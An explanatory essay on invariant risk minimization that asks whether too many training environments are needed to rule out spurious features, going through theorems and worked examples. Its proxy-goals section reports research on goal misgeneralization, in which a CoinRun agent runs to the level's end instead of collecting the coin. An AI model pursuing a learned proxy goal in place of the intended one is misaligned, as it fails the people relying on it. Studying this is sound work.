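# Whether the number of training environments needed makes invariance learning infeasible for high-dimensional proxies

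## The argument that high-dimensional proxies need too many training environments

Invariance learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training models that keep working when conditions change. A developer collects data under several conditions and trains the model to use only features whose relation to the right answer is the same in all of them. The idea grew out of statistical work on telling causes from correlations. It matters for AI safety because an agent can learn the wrong goal in much the same way as an image classifier learns the wrong feature. The main theoretical objection is that, in the simplest mathematical models, the common methods need more sets of training conditions than there are misleading features, and a modern network may have thousands of misleading features it could use.

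### Environments, spurious features and proxies

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) start *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a beach.

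A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label ("cow" or "camel") can change from one setting to another. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, since cows have the same shape in any country. A spurious feature, or a combination of several, becomes a proxy when a model uses it in place of the feature its designers intended. A spurious feature can still have a causal link to the label. For example, it can be an effect of the label but follow the label more closely in some places than in others. For this reason, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the term "environmental" features instead.

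The network's earlier layers turn the photograph's pixels into a vector of internal activations, called the representation, and the final layer makes its prediction from this vector. Some directions in the representation space carry information about shape and others about greenness.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the data and finds the model with the lowest average error. Nothing in this process favours the shape over the grass, so if grass predicts the label well in the pooled data, ERM will use it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling and shuffling discard the one piece of information that could help, which is where each example came from. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80% of the cow photographs from the first and 90% of those from the second. Each country is then an environment, meaning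 a training distribution in which the true relation to the label is the same as elsewhere but other correlations may differ. (In reinforcement learning, the word usually means the world an agent acts in.) Two random halves of one dataset would not count as separate environments, because both would follow the same distribution.

Suppose also that camels stand in desert in the same proportions and that there are as many camels as cows. A green background then means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. A classifier that receives only the background must output the same probability for green in both countries, so it will be wrong in at least one.

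### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this observation into a training objective, invariant risk minimization or IRM. Write Φ for the function that computes the representation, w for the classifier on top of it, and R^e for the average error in environment e. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

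The sum on the left is ERM with each environment counted equally. The constraint requires w to be the best possible classifier for this representation in each environment separately. A representation consisting of the background violates the constraint because the best classifier differs between the two countries, while a representation consisting of the shape satisfies it. The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so researchers add a penalty to the ERM loss that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment, weighted by a coefficient λ.

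Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on classifying images of handwritten digits as below five or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. Colour was therefore a better predictor than shape in both training environments. ERM scored 17.1% at test, far worse than guessing. IRM scored 66.9%, compared with 73.0% for a network given the images in grey.

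Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, got a similar result with text. They inserted a token that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and trained a linear classifier on the fixed 768-dimensional representation of a small language model, DistilBERT. At test, where the token always disagreed with the label, ERM scored 14.7% and IRM 72.8% at telling thriller plots from romance plots. On data like the training data, IRM was about two points less accurate than ERM. When the two environments were identical, IRM reduced to ERM.

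Two environments were enough in both experiments, but the experimenters had planted only one cue in each. The number of environments starts to matter when there is more than one cue. Suppose the representation measures greenness and brightness. Cow photographs average 1 on greenness and 2 on brightness in the first country, and 2 and 1 in the second. Camel photographs average the negatives of these values, and the scatter around the averages is the same everywhere and independent between the two measurements. Each feature's relation to the label changes between countries, so IRM would reject either feature on its own. Their sum, however, averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, and one classifier on the sum is optimal in both. The sum is a constant proxy, meaning that it predicts the label equally well in every training environment, so comparing those environments cannot reveal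 that it is spurious. Ruling out both features and their sum takes a third environment, such as a country where cows average 2 on both features. The sum's relation to the label would be different there, and no other weighting of the two features would have the same relation to the label in all three countries.

### Proxy goals

An agent that learns from reward can face the same ambiguity about its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which an agent may pursue in place of the intended goal because the two agreed in training. The paper classifies a maze as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. Training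 in such a maze, however long, never produces a signal against the proxy goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the failure in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The program generated training levels with different layouts and hazards, but always put the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places at test, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In the sense used for cows and camels, all the training levels made up one environment, because "move right" was a constant proxy for "get the coin" across them. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

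*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma to the same effect, that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. The goals need not agree on every training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, then some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere still passes as near-optimal. A single proxy, such as a corner or a coin's position, is easy to vary once somebody has noticed it. Rich settings are harder because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, any difficult objective has many proxies and sub-goals there, and many of them are easier to learn than the objective itself.

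### The infeasibility argument

The case against relying on invariance learning to exclude all of them runs as follows.

1. With IRM and similar methods, training excludes every spurious feature only if the number of environments exceeds the spurious dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which spurious features can vary.
2. The representations that networks form of images, text and agent trajectories have thousands of spurious dimensions.
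3. Developers have few labelled environments, perhaps a handful of hospitals, countries or simulators.
4. A trained model may rely on any proxy that its training environments fail to exclude.
5. Therefore invariance learning cannot rule out proxies in such models, or proxy goals in agents built on them.

Premise 1 rests on a theorem that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved for linear models. The theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more photographs from the same two countries would not reduce the number of environments a developer needs. Suppose that ten of DistilBERT's 768 dimensions carry invariant features. A sufficient condition in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) would then require 759 environments that differ from one another in every spurious direction. If all the environments have the same spurious correlations,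 the problem is unsolvable at any sample size. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives cases where IRM misses the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, introduced the term "environment complexity" for the number of training environments a method needs to exclude all spurious features. They call a requirement that grows linearly with the spurious dimension "prohibitive for realistic applications", giving the example of a diagnostic system trained on data from a few hospitals that must work in many others. They also propose a method that, under somewhat different assumptions, needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with that dimension. Rosenfeld and colleagues are similarly pessimistic, writing that "for complex,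 high-dimensional data we would expect" fewer environments than invariant features, and far fewer invariant features than environmental ones.

Both are the researchers' expectations. Neither paper counts the spurious dimensions of a real representation or the environments in a real training set. Premise 1 has been proved under certain assumptions. Premises 2 and 3 began as reasonable guesses, and most of the dispute is about them. Arjovsky and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for linear models that requires more environments as the representation grows, but they describe it as pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

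There are four replies to this argument. The first is that spurious correlations are low-rank. A representation may have thousands of directions, but the correlations that differ between environments may vary along only a few of them, in which case premise 2 should count only those few (the rank of variation). Zhou and colleagues allow for this, noting that fewer environments can suffice if the spurious variation is low-dimensional. The second is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the features that are easiest to learn. If networks only ever use a few simple features, premise 4 is false for nearly all the proxies counted in premise 2. The third is that pretraining on a very large mixed corpus already supplies many unlabelled environments, which contradicts premise 3 if they can serve the same purpose as labelled ones. The fourth also challenges premise 3: developers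 can make environments by editing data (counterfactual augmentation), for instance by pasting the cow onto sand and keeping the label "cow".

A preference for simple features can shorten the list of proxies to worry about, but it can also lead the network to learn one of those that remain. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues observe that a large patch of green is often simpler to detect than a cow.

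### Two questions to keep apart

Premise 4 combines two different questions. The first is whether a method identifies the invariant features, meaning that its criterion, applied to the given environments, admits only predictors that use no other features. The answer depends on the method and the environments, and a mathematical argument can settle it without training any network. The second is whether a particular trained model relies on a proxy, which takes an experiment on that model.

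A model can fail to learn a proxy even when its training doesn't rule that proxy out. Langosco and colleagues list necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization, including a proxy that agrees with the reward in training but diverges from it later. They say these conditions are "by no means sufficient", since the outcome depends mostly on which goals the network and the training algorithm favour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a near-optimal policy with the wrong goal exists, but acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish whether training would find it.

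Invariance learning can also fail when there are enough environments. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which the invariant direction is the unique best answer and an exhaustive search would find it from a moderate amount of data. No efficient algorithm can find it, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In a more everyday case, Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly to favourable ones and Adam Sandler mostly to unfavourable ones. The names agreed with the sentiment 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, which should have been enough to expose one cue. They measured reliance on the names by how much accuracy fell when the untouched reviews were given the misleading name. It fell by 18.6 points for ERM and 14.6 for IRM with a light penalty (λ = 10). A penalty ten times as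 heavy reduced the drop to 4.9 points, a figure they treat with caution because errors on the two classes partly cancel, but it also lowered accuracy on the untouched reviews.

The experimenters could make that measurement because they knew which names to swap. A test of reliance covers only the proxies that somebody has thought of, while a proof of identification, where available, also covers the rest. For proxy goals, this difference is the main concern, because the goal a developer most wants to exclude may be one that nobody has written down.

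## Proofs that the number of environments must exceed the number of spurious dimensions

Premise 1 of the infeasibility argument comes from a model that a patient reader can solve with pencil and paper. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe each example by a label y and two groups of features. The label is +1 (say, "cow") with a fixed probability and −1 ("camel") otherwise. Given the label, the features follow bell-shaped Gaussian distributions:

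$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The d_c invariant features in z_c have the same average μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. The d_e spurious features in z_e have an average μ_e that depends on the environment e, and their variance may depend on e too. The number d_e is the spurious dimension. A learner receives only an input x = f(z_c, z_e), such as an image, where f mixes the features without losing any of them.

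The learner has E training environments and aims to find the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses z_c alone. This predictor's error is the same in every environment. If the averages of the spurious features can take any value at test time, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error.

### The threshold for linear representations

Theorem 5.1 covers the case where f and the representation are both linear, so that each component of the representation is a weighted sum of features. It has two halves:

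- With more than d_e environments, any representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and predicts anything at all gives zero weight to every spurious feature. IRM's solution is then the optimal invariant predictor.
- With d_e environments or fewer, some representation that keeps spurious features satisfies the constraint, and its training error is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

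With too few environments, a proxy can satisfy IRM's constraint. IRM selects the predictor with the lowest error among those that satisfy the constraint, so it will then use the proxy.

The proof relies on one formula. If a measurement averages m for cows and −m for camels, with variance s², the best classifier multiplies it by 2m/s². IRM's constraint requires this multiplier to be the same in every environment. Consider a weighted sum of spurious features, p·z_e, where the list of weights p has length one. Its average for cows in environment e is p·μ_e and its variance is σ_e², so it satisfies the constraint whenever

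$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where μ̃ is a constant. Each environment contributes one equation, and the unknowns are the d_e weights in p. If there are no more equations than unknowns, a solution exists as long as the averages are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A representation made of z_c and this one sum has the same best classifier in all the training environments. Its error is lower than that of z_c alone because the sum carries extra information about the label. The sum of greenness and brightness in the two-country example was a proxy of this kind.

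Each additional environment adds an equation, which removes one degree of freedom. With 1,000 spurious features and 10 environments, the proof gives a representation that keeps 991 independent spurious directions and still satisfies the constraint. One of these directions is the proxy. The training averages along the other 990 are all zero, so the best classifier gives them no weight in any training environment.

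When the variances are equal, the condition means that all the training averages lie on one flat surface perpendicular to p. Two points in a plane always lie on a common line, and three points in space always lie on a common plane. In general, d_e points in d_e dimensions always lie on such a surface, but one more point usually lies off it.

### A worked example with two spurious features

Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and cows and camels are equally common. Cows average (1, 0) on these features in the first environment and (0.5, 1) in the second. A direction p gives the same average in both only if p₁ = 0.5p₁ + p₂, so its second weight must be half its first. The unit vector in this direction is (2, 1)/√5, and cows average 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 along it in both environments. A classifier that uses only the projection onto this vector is about 81% accurate in each.

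We add one invariant feature with average 1 and variance 1, which is 84% accurate by itself. The best classifier that uses this feature and the proxy is 91% accurate in both training environments. The table shows how the three classifiers perform in two environments that the developer may not have seen.

| Environment | Cows' average on the spurious features | Average along the proxy | Proxy alone | Invariant feature alone | Both |
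|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | (1, 0) | 0.894 | 81% | 84% | 91% |
| Second training environment | (0.5, 1) | 0.894 | 81% | 84% | 91% |
| Possible third environment | (−1, 0.5) | −0.671 | 25% | 84% | 62% |
| Test environment | (−1, −0.5) | −1.118 | 13% | 84% | 50% |

Training on the third environment would exclude the proxy, because its best multiplier there is −1.34, compared with 1.79 in the other two. No other direction scores the same in the first two environments, so no proxy would be left. With only the first two environments, IRM would return the 91% classifier, which would do no better than chance in the test environment. The invariant feature alone would have stayed at 84%.

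Several alternatives to IRM also fail to detect this proxy. One penalizes the variance of the error across environments. In this example the error is the same in both training environments, so the penalty is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the theorem to that method for environments with equal variances, and use a slightly different proxy to show that the method also fails when the variances are unequal.

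The threshold needs a small correction when the variances differ across environments. The first half of the theorem assumes that the environments are not degenerate, and the part of that assumption about variances cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. Take one invariant feature with average 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with average 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and average 2 and variance 3 in the second. There are more environments than spurious dimensions, but the best multiplier for the mixture 2.414·z_c + z_e is exactly 1 in both environments, and the mixture predicts better than the invariant feature alone. A third environment is needed to exclude the mixture, because the spurious feature's variance changes as well as its average. With a thousand spurious dimensions, one extra environment makes no practical difference.

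### A predictor that uses only spurious features

Theorem 5.1 does not establish how much a proxy contributes, so IRM's solution could still be close to the invariant one if the proxy added little information. Theorem 5.3 shows that with d_e environments or fewer, a predictor that ignores the invariant features can satisfy IRM's constraint. Under a mild condition on how unequal the two labels are, this predictor makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where the proxy's signal is stronger than that of the invariant features. In the worked example, an invariant feature with an average of 0.5 instead of 1 would be 69% accurate, compared with 81% for the proxy.

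The proxy's strength depends on how many equations it has to satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated environments with random means and found that, with unit variance, the best proxy stayed stronger than invariant features of typical strength until there were roughly d_e − d_c environments. By that rule, a problem with 1,000 spurious and 10 invariant features would need about 990 environments before the invariant features became the better predictor. Even with fewer environments, IRM would not choose the purely spurious predictor, because combining the proxy with the invariant features gives a lower error. The result shows that the invariance constraint alone rules out little.

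### Why pixel counts are the wrong number

The original IRM paper also contains a count. In Theorem 9, Arjovsky and colleagues assume a linear relation between the invariant features and the label, and an input x that is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious variables. If a representation has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input, then

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently diverse environments guarantee that a predictor which is invariant across them is invariant everywhere. Here d is the number of input dimensions.

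The required number of environments depends on d because a representation of rank r discards d − r of the input's d directions. If a predictor other than the truly invariant one satisfies the constraint in some environment, it has an error vector for that environment that must lie among the discarded directions. Diverse environments produce error vectors that together span more than d − r directions, so these vectors cannot all lie among the discarded ones, and no such predictor can satisfy the constraint in every environment.

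Theorem 5.1 gives a different count because its proof expresses the representation in terms of the underlying features, z_c and z_e. An image may have far more pixels than underlying features, and pixels that repeat the same information add no equations to solve. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the network in the coloured-digits experiment received 14 × 14 images in two colour channels, or 392 input values. For a representation of rank 1, Theorem 9 requires about 783 environments. For the single planted cue, Theorem 5.1 requires two, the number used in the experiment. Neither theorem covers a non-linear network trained on images, but the comparison shows why Arjovsky and colleagues could call their own condition pessimistic.

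The number of pixels or tokens in an input therefore doesn't show that invariance learning is infeasible, for two reasons. Theorem 9 proves only that a certain number of environments is sufficient, so it doesn't show that fewer would fail. The input size is also only an upper bound on the spurious dimension in a linear model, because a linear f cannot pack more features into the input than the input has dimensions. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values but may have far fewer spurious dimensions, and the length of a million-token prompt likewise doesn't determine whether the text carries ten spurious features or ten thousand.

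In slides for a conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the older condition could require as many environments as the input has dimensions ("think images"). They leave open whether stronger assumptions could reduce their own requirement to the square root or the logarithm of d_e.

### Non-linear representations

Neural networks are nonlinear, and so is the way shape and greenness combine in a photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would still remove a degree of freedom in this setting, but they could not find a suitable condition to prove it. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that this counting argument fails, by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. The construction below sets all variances to 1.

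1. Draw a ball around each training average μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e, which is where the other class lies. Give each ball a radius of √(ε·d_e), with ε a little above 1. Points from a Gaussian in many dimensions lie at a distance of about √d_e from its centre, so the balls contain nearly all the training data. For ε = 2 and d_e = 1,000, the theorem puts the share left outside below one in 10⁵⁴.
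2. Let the representation output z_c inside the balls, with zeros in place of the spurious features. Outside the balls, let it output z_c and z_e together.
3. Put the ordinary ERM classifier on top, with its weights for both groups of features. Inside the balls the spurious weights multiply zeros, so the predictions match those of the optimal invariant predictor.
4. Compute IRM's penalty. Only points outside the balls contribute to it, and it shrinks with the square of their share. A developer would need a number of examples exponential in d_e to tell this predictor from the invariant one.
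5. Test the predictor in an environment whose average is far from every training average and every mirror image. Nearly all the examples now fall outside the balls, so the representation passes on the spurious features and the predictions are those of ERM. If the new average is a sufficiently large reversed mixture of the training averages, more than 97% of the predictions are wrong.

In a linear model, a constraint that holds near the training data holds everywhere, because a linear function has the same weights in every region. A flexible representation's behavior near one environment's data does not restrict its behavior far away, so Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments must approximately cover the space of possible environments. This can take far more environments than a number that grows linearly with d_e, the number of spurious features. Suppose each training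 environment covers all test environments whose spurious features have averages within some distance of its own, and those averages can fall anywhere in a ball with twice that radius. Doubling the radius of a ball in d_e dimensions multiplies its volume by 2 to the power d_e, so covering it takes at least that many environments. That is 1,024 environments for ten spurious features, and a number with more than 300 digits for a thousand. With such coverage, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to work about as well as IRM.

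Theorem 6.1, however, proves only that a bad predictor exists. That predictor changes its behavior exactly where the training data end, and the theorem does not imply that gradient descent would find such a predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* attributes the result to environments that barely overlap, which let the representation memorize the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest in their slides that limiting the complexity of the representation might help. Still, their theorem shows that IRM's criterion cannot guarantee anything far from the training environments without some added assumption about the network.

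### Failures that more environments do not cure

All the arguments so far concern proxies that a further environment would expose, but Kamath and colleagues found one that remains undetected however many environments are added. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits. X₁ represents the digit's shape and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. X₂ represents colour and agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Both bits and the label are coded as +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

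The practical version of IRM does not compare all possible classifiers. It only checks whether multiplying the model's whole output by some constant would lower the error in any environment. For a predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂, no such rescaling helps when

$$a^2+b^2+1.6\,abm=0.8\,a+bm,$$

where m is the correlation between colour and label in that environment (0.6 and 0.5 in the two training environments, and −1 if colour always points to the wrong label). With a = 0.625, the two terms that contain m cancel. What remains is a² + b² = 0.8a, which gives b = ±0.331. The predictor 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂ therefore passes the check for every value of m, so no environment of this type can reveal that it uses colour.

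It also has a lower training loss than the truly invariant predictor, 0.8·X₁, so practical IRM selects it. It gives colour more weight than ERM does (0.331 against 0.246). When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. Practical IRM still selects it if we add more training environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time.

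The damage in this example is to the model's confidence and not its accuracy, because all three predictors still follow the shape when they have to pick one label. The failure comes from the practical version of IRM rather than the idea of invariance, since the full version, which compares unrestricted classifiers, finds the right predictor from any two distinct environments of this kind. In neural networks trained on the corresponding coloured digits, practical IRM did about as badly as ERM rather than worse. The predicted gap became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

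Kamath and colleagues show that full IRM can also fail. They construct two features that both have an unchanging relation to the label, although the second is often absent in some environments. If the second feature is common during training, IRM selects it, and the resulting predictor can be nearly useless in an environment where that feature is rare. They also construct a family of environments that varies continuously with one parameter between 0 and 1. Even if training includes all of the infinitely many environments between 0 and ¼, some predictors are invariant across that range but not beyond it.

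Their positive result uses a stricter notion of smooth change, under which the environments in any small range determine all the others. If the inputs can also take only finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM. A representation can then group the inputs in only finitely many ways, so a coincidence like the direction (2, 1)/√5 almost never occurs. Gaussian features have a continuum of directions, so some direction can always match a small number of environments. For infinite input spaces, the corresponding guarantee needs a continuous range of training environments.

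### What the proofs assume

Theorem 5.1 assumes unlimited data, which strengthens its lower bound but makes its positive half optimistic, because real samples are finite. Zhou and colleagues show that in a linear-Gaussian model with k invariant dimensions out of d, the best achievable precision depends on k(d − k), which is 7,580 for ten invariant dimensions out of 768, and on the total number of examples across all environments. Examples from different environments can therefore be pooled to estimate the invariant directions, but only once the environments differ enough to identify them. Sampling noise also breaks IRM's exact constraint. When Kamath and colleagues imitated a finite sample in the two-bit problem by shifting the agreement rates of three training environments by at most half a percentage point, the exactly constrained method returned a predictor that always outputs zero.

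The proofs also assume known environment labels, without which a developer cannot even write down IRM's constraint.

A third assumption is exact optimization. Theorem 5.1 describes the global minimum of the constrained problem, whereas training minimizes a penalized loss with many local minima. In a small synthetic check, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned it carefully.

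The requirement depends mainly on the assumption that test environments can be anything. In the worked example, two training environments are too few because the test average may be (−1, −0.5). If the developer had known that every future average would lie on the straight line through (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), the proxy would have stayed 81% accurate and a third environment would have been unnecessary. In general, fewer environments are needed when the spurious correlations vary along only a few directions. The requirement also changes if the goal is good performance on average. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) treats environments as random draws from a distribution. The number needed then depends on a measure of how rich the class of models is, which can be small even when there are many spurious features.

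## Proofs that fewer environments can be enough

Theorem 5.1 shows that IRM can use a proxy when there are no more environments than spurious features, but it assumes that the averages of those features in the training environments are linearly independent. Suppose there are six environments and 1,000 spurious features, and all six averages lie in the same five-dimensional subspace. Six vectors in five dimensions cannot be linearly independent, so this result doesn't apply. In the same Gaussian model, a condition based on rank instead of dimension also covers this case.

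### The column-space condition

IRM's constraint admits a weighted sum p·z_e of spurious features if p·μ_e = σ_e²μ̃ in every training environment. Dividing both sides by σ_e² leaves the same constant on the right of every equation. Now make the vectors μ_e/σ_e² the rows of a matrix M, with one row for each environment and one column for each spurious feature. Together the equations become

$$M p=\tilde\mu\,\mathbf 1,$$

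where **1** is a column of ones. A sum that predicts the label has μ̃ ≠ 0, and rescaling p changes only the constant. A proxy made of spurious features therefore survives exactly when the all-ones vector lies in the column space of M, which is the set of vectors that weighted sums of M's columns can produce.

The column space of M has dimension equal to M's rank and lies in a space with one dimension per environment. If the rows are linearly independent, the rank equals the number of environments, so the column space fills the whole space and must contain the all-ones vector. This is the lower half of Theorem 5.1 again. When there are more environments than the rank of M, the column space is a lower-dimensional subspace, like a plane through the origin in three dimensions, and a subspace in an arbitrary position almost never contains a particular vector such as the all-ones vector.

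In the example the rank is at most five, so six environments will generally exclude every proxy, whereas a requirement based on the number of dimensions would be 1,001. If the noise variances also differ, excluding mixtures of invariant and spurious features can require a seventh. The other 995 directions carry no information about the label in training, so IRM's solution gives them zero weight. The weight stays at zero in any later environment, even if those directions become positively or negatively correlated with the label. Training environments with a low rank can therefore still support a worst-case guarantee.

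### Constant proxies

The word "generally" rules out coincidences but not structure. Take three countries and two spurious features, the greenness of the background and a stock agency's watermark, each with noise variance 1. Cows average (1, 0.5) on these features in the first country, (0.2, 0.5) in the second and (0.7, 0.5) in the third. The matrix M is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.2&0.5\\0.7&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

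The matrix has rank two and there are three environments, but the watermark column is half the all-ones vector, so IRM will reject greenness and keep the watermark. A classifier that uses the watermark alone is 69% accurate in all three countries, but it would be 31% accurate in a country where the agency marked camels instead of cows. Each additional country supplied by the same agency adds another row ending in 0.5, so adding more of them would not make IRM reject the watermark.

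Subtracting the average row from every row of M tests whether the all-ones vector is in the column space. The subtraction removes whatever the environments share, and the rank falls by one if the vector is in the column space and otherwise stays the same. In this example it falls from two to one. With equal noise variances, the remaining rank is the rank of variation, the number of independent directions in which the spurious correlations differ across environments.

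This complicates the first reply to the infeasibility argument, which was that spurious correlations are low-rank. Two representations can each have 1,000 spurious dimensions and a rank of variation of five. A handful of environments is enough if the other 995 directions are unrelated to the label in training, but no number of similar environments is enough if some of those directions are related to the label in the same way in every environment. Any method that works by comparing those environments, not only IRM, will mistake the watermark for an invariant feature.

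The condition has two limits. One is that it assumes isotropic noise, meaning that all the spurious features in an environment have independent noise of the same variance. Chen and colleagues work with a general covariance matrix Σ_e, for which a proxy with weights u survives if

$$u^\top\Sigma_e u=u^\top\mu_e\quad\text{in every training environment}.$$

With isotropic noise, this reduces to the column-space condition, but otherwise a low rank is not enough. Suppose greenness averages 1 for cows in one country and 2 in another, with noise variance 1 in both, while image graininess averages 0 in both but has variance 1 in the first country and 3 in the second. Graininess is unrelated to the label. The mean of the two features has average 0.5 and variance 0.5 in the first country, and average 1 and variance 1 in the second. The best multiplier is 2 in both, so the invariance condition does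 not rule out this proxy, because the change in noise offsets the change in greenness. The result is also limited to linear representations. A non-linear representation that behaves differently near the training data than elsewhere can satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly, whatever the rank.

### Identifying the whole invariant subspace

Zhou and colleagues arrive at similar algebra for a numerical label. In their main model each spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient, plus noise of variance 1, and the vector of coefficients μ_e changes with the environment. They collect the changes in an environment-difference matrix,

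$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top,$$

whose rank is the rank of variation. With d dimensions in total and k invariant ones, they prove that if this rank reaches d − k, the training distributions determine the invariant subspace (the space that the invariant features span), apart from coincidences of probability zero. Since E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, full rank takes at least d − k + 1 environments. If the coefficients never change, F is zero and no amount of data helps.

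With the 1,000 spurious features from before, this condition requires 1,001 environments, while six were enough for IRM to avoid every proxy. The numbers differ because Zhou and colleagues aim to identify the invariant subspace, which they call identifiable if it is the only k-dimensional subspace whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Replacing one invariant direction with pure noise produces another subspace that meets this definition, because noise is unrelated to the label in every environment. Identification therefore requires exposing every spurious direction, including those no sensible predictor would use. A developer who only wants a model without proxies doesn't need to identify the subspace. The full-rank condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so it doesn't show that even identification needs a thousand environments.

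Zhou and colleagues emphasize how much the environments differ rather than how many there are. In this model, their separation parameter γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the coefficient of any one feature. As they point out, γ can be large even when the environments hardly differ along some direction. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the environments differ along the direction in which they differ least. The table uses the same three countries as before, with only the watermark in the third changed.

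| Third country (greenness, watermark) | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F | Surviving proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0 | the watermark |
| (0.7, 0.45) | 0.8 | 0.005 | none |
| (0.7, 0) | 0.8 | 0.48 | none |

In the middle row, the environments exclude the watermark on paper. In practice a developer would have to distinguish an average of 0.45 from one of 0.5. For such cases Zhou and colleagues derive a critical sample size per environment,

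$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where |E| is the number of environments. With fewer than half as many examples, every estimator has a large error on some problem of this type. With more than twice as many, some estimator has an error that shrinks steadily as data accumulate. Halving γ quadruples the requirement. When γ misrepresents the weakest direction, the smallest eigenvalue of F takes the place of γ², so the middle row needs roughly a hundred times as much data as the bottom one.

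The theorem behind the formula can't justify using fewer than d − k + 1 environments, although the formula seems to let a few very different environments replace many similar ones, and Zhou and colleagues draw roughly that lesson from it. The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least some fixed fraction of γ². That eigenvalue is then above zero, so F has full rank, which requires at least d − k + 1 environments.

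They also suggest a diagnostic for real representations, which is to compute the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments and take the median over features. The median detects constant proxies poorly. If 60% of the features vary strongly and the other 40% never vary, the median will still be high, suggesting that the environments vary enough.

### Two environments and a hard search

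More environments don't remove every obstacle. Zhou and colleagues show this with hard two-environment problems. Each starts from a search problem in which the label depends on one hidden direction that involves only a few of many features. They assume that no efficient algorithm can find this direction. They then draw separate samples for each environment and add one spurious feature, equal to the label times a coefficient, plus noise. The coefficient differs between the two environments.

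The score used to rank candidate directions rewards predicting the label and penalizes any change in covariance with the label across environments. Exhaustive search for the best score takes exponential time. An efficient algorithm that came reasonably close to the hidden direction would also solve the original search problem, contradicting the assumption that no efficient algorithm can.

The environments in this construction are enough to identify the proxy, a spurious feature whose covariance with the label differs between them. A learner can efficiently estimate both covariances and drop the feature, but it cannot efficiently find the invariant signal, so it may have little else to predict with. ERM in the same position would rely on the proxy.

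The hardness assumption resembles a well-studied conjecture about finding a hidden cluster of fully connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the known results about that problem. A simpler version, where the covariances between features and label reveal the hidden direction, can be easy to solve. They also list structures that make recovery feasible, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label shift noticeably while those of the invariant features stay the same. Their result covers the worst case, and they say many practical problems are easier.

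### More information from each environment

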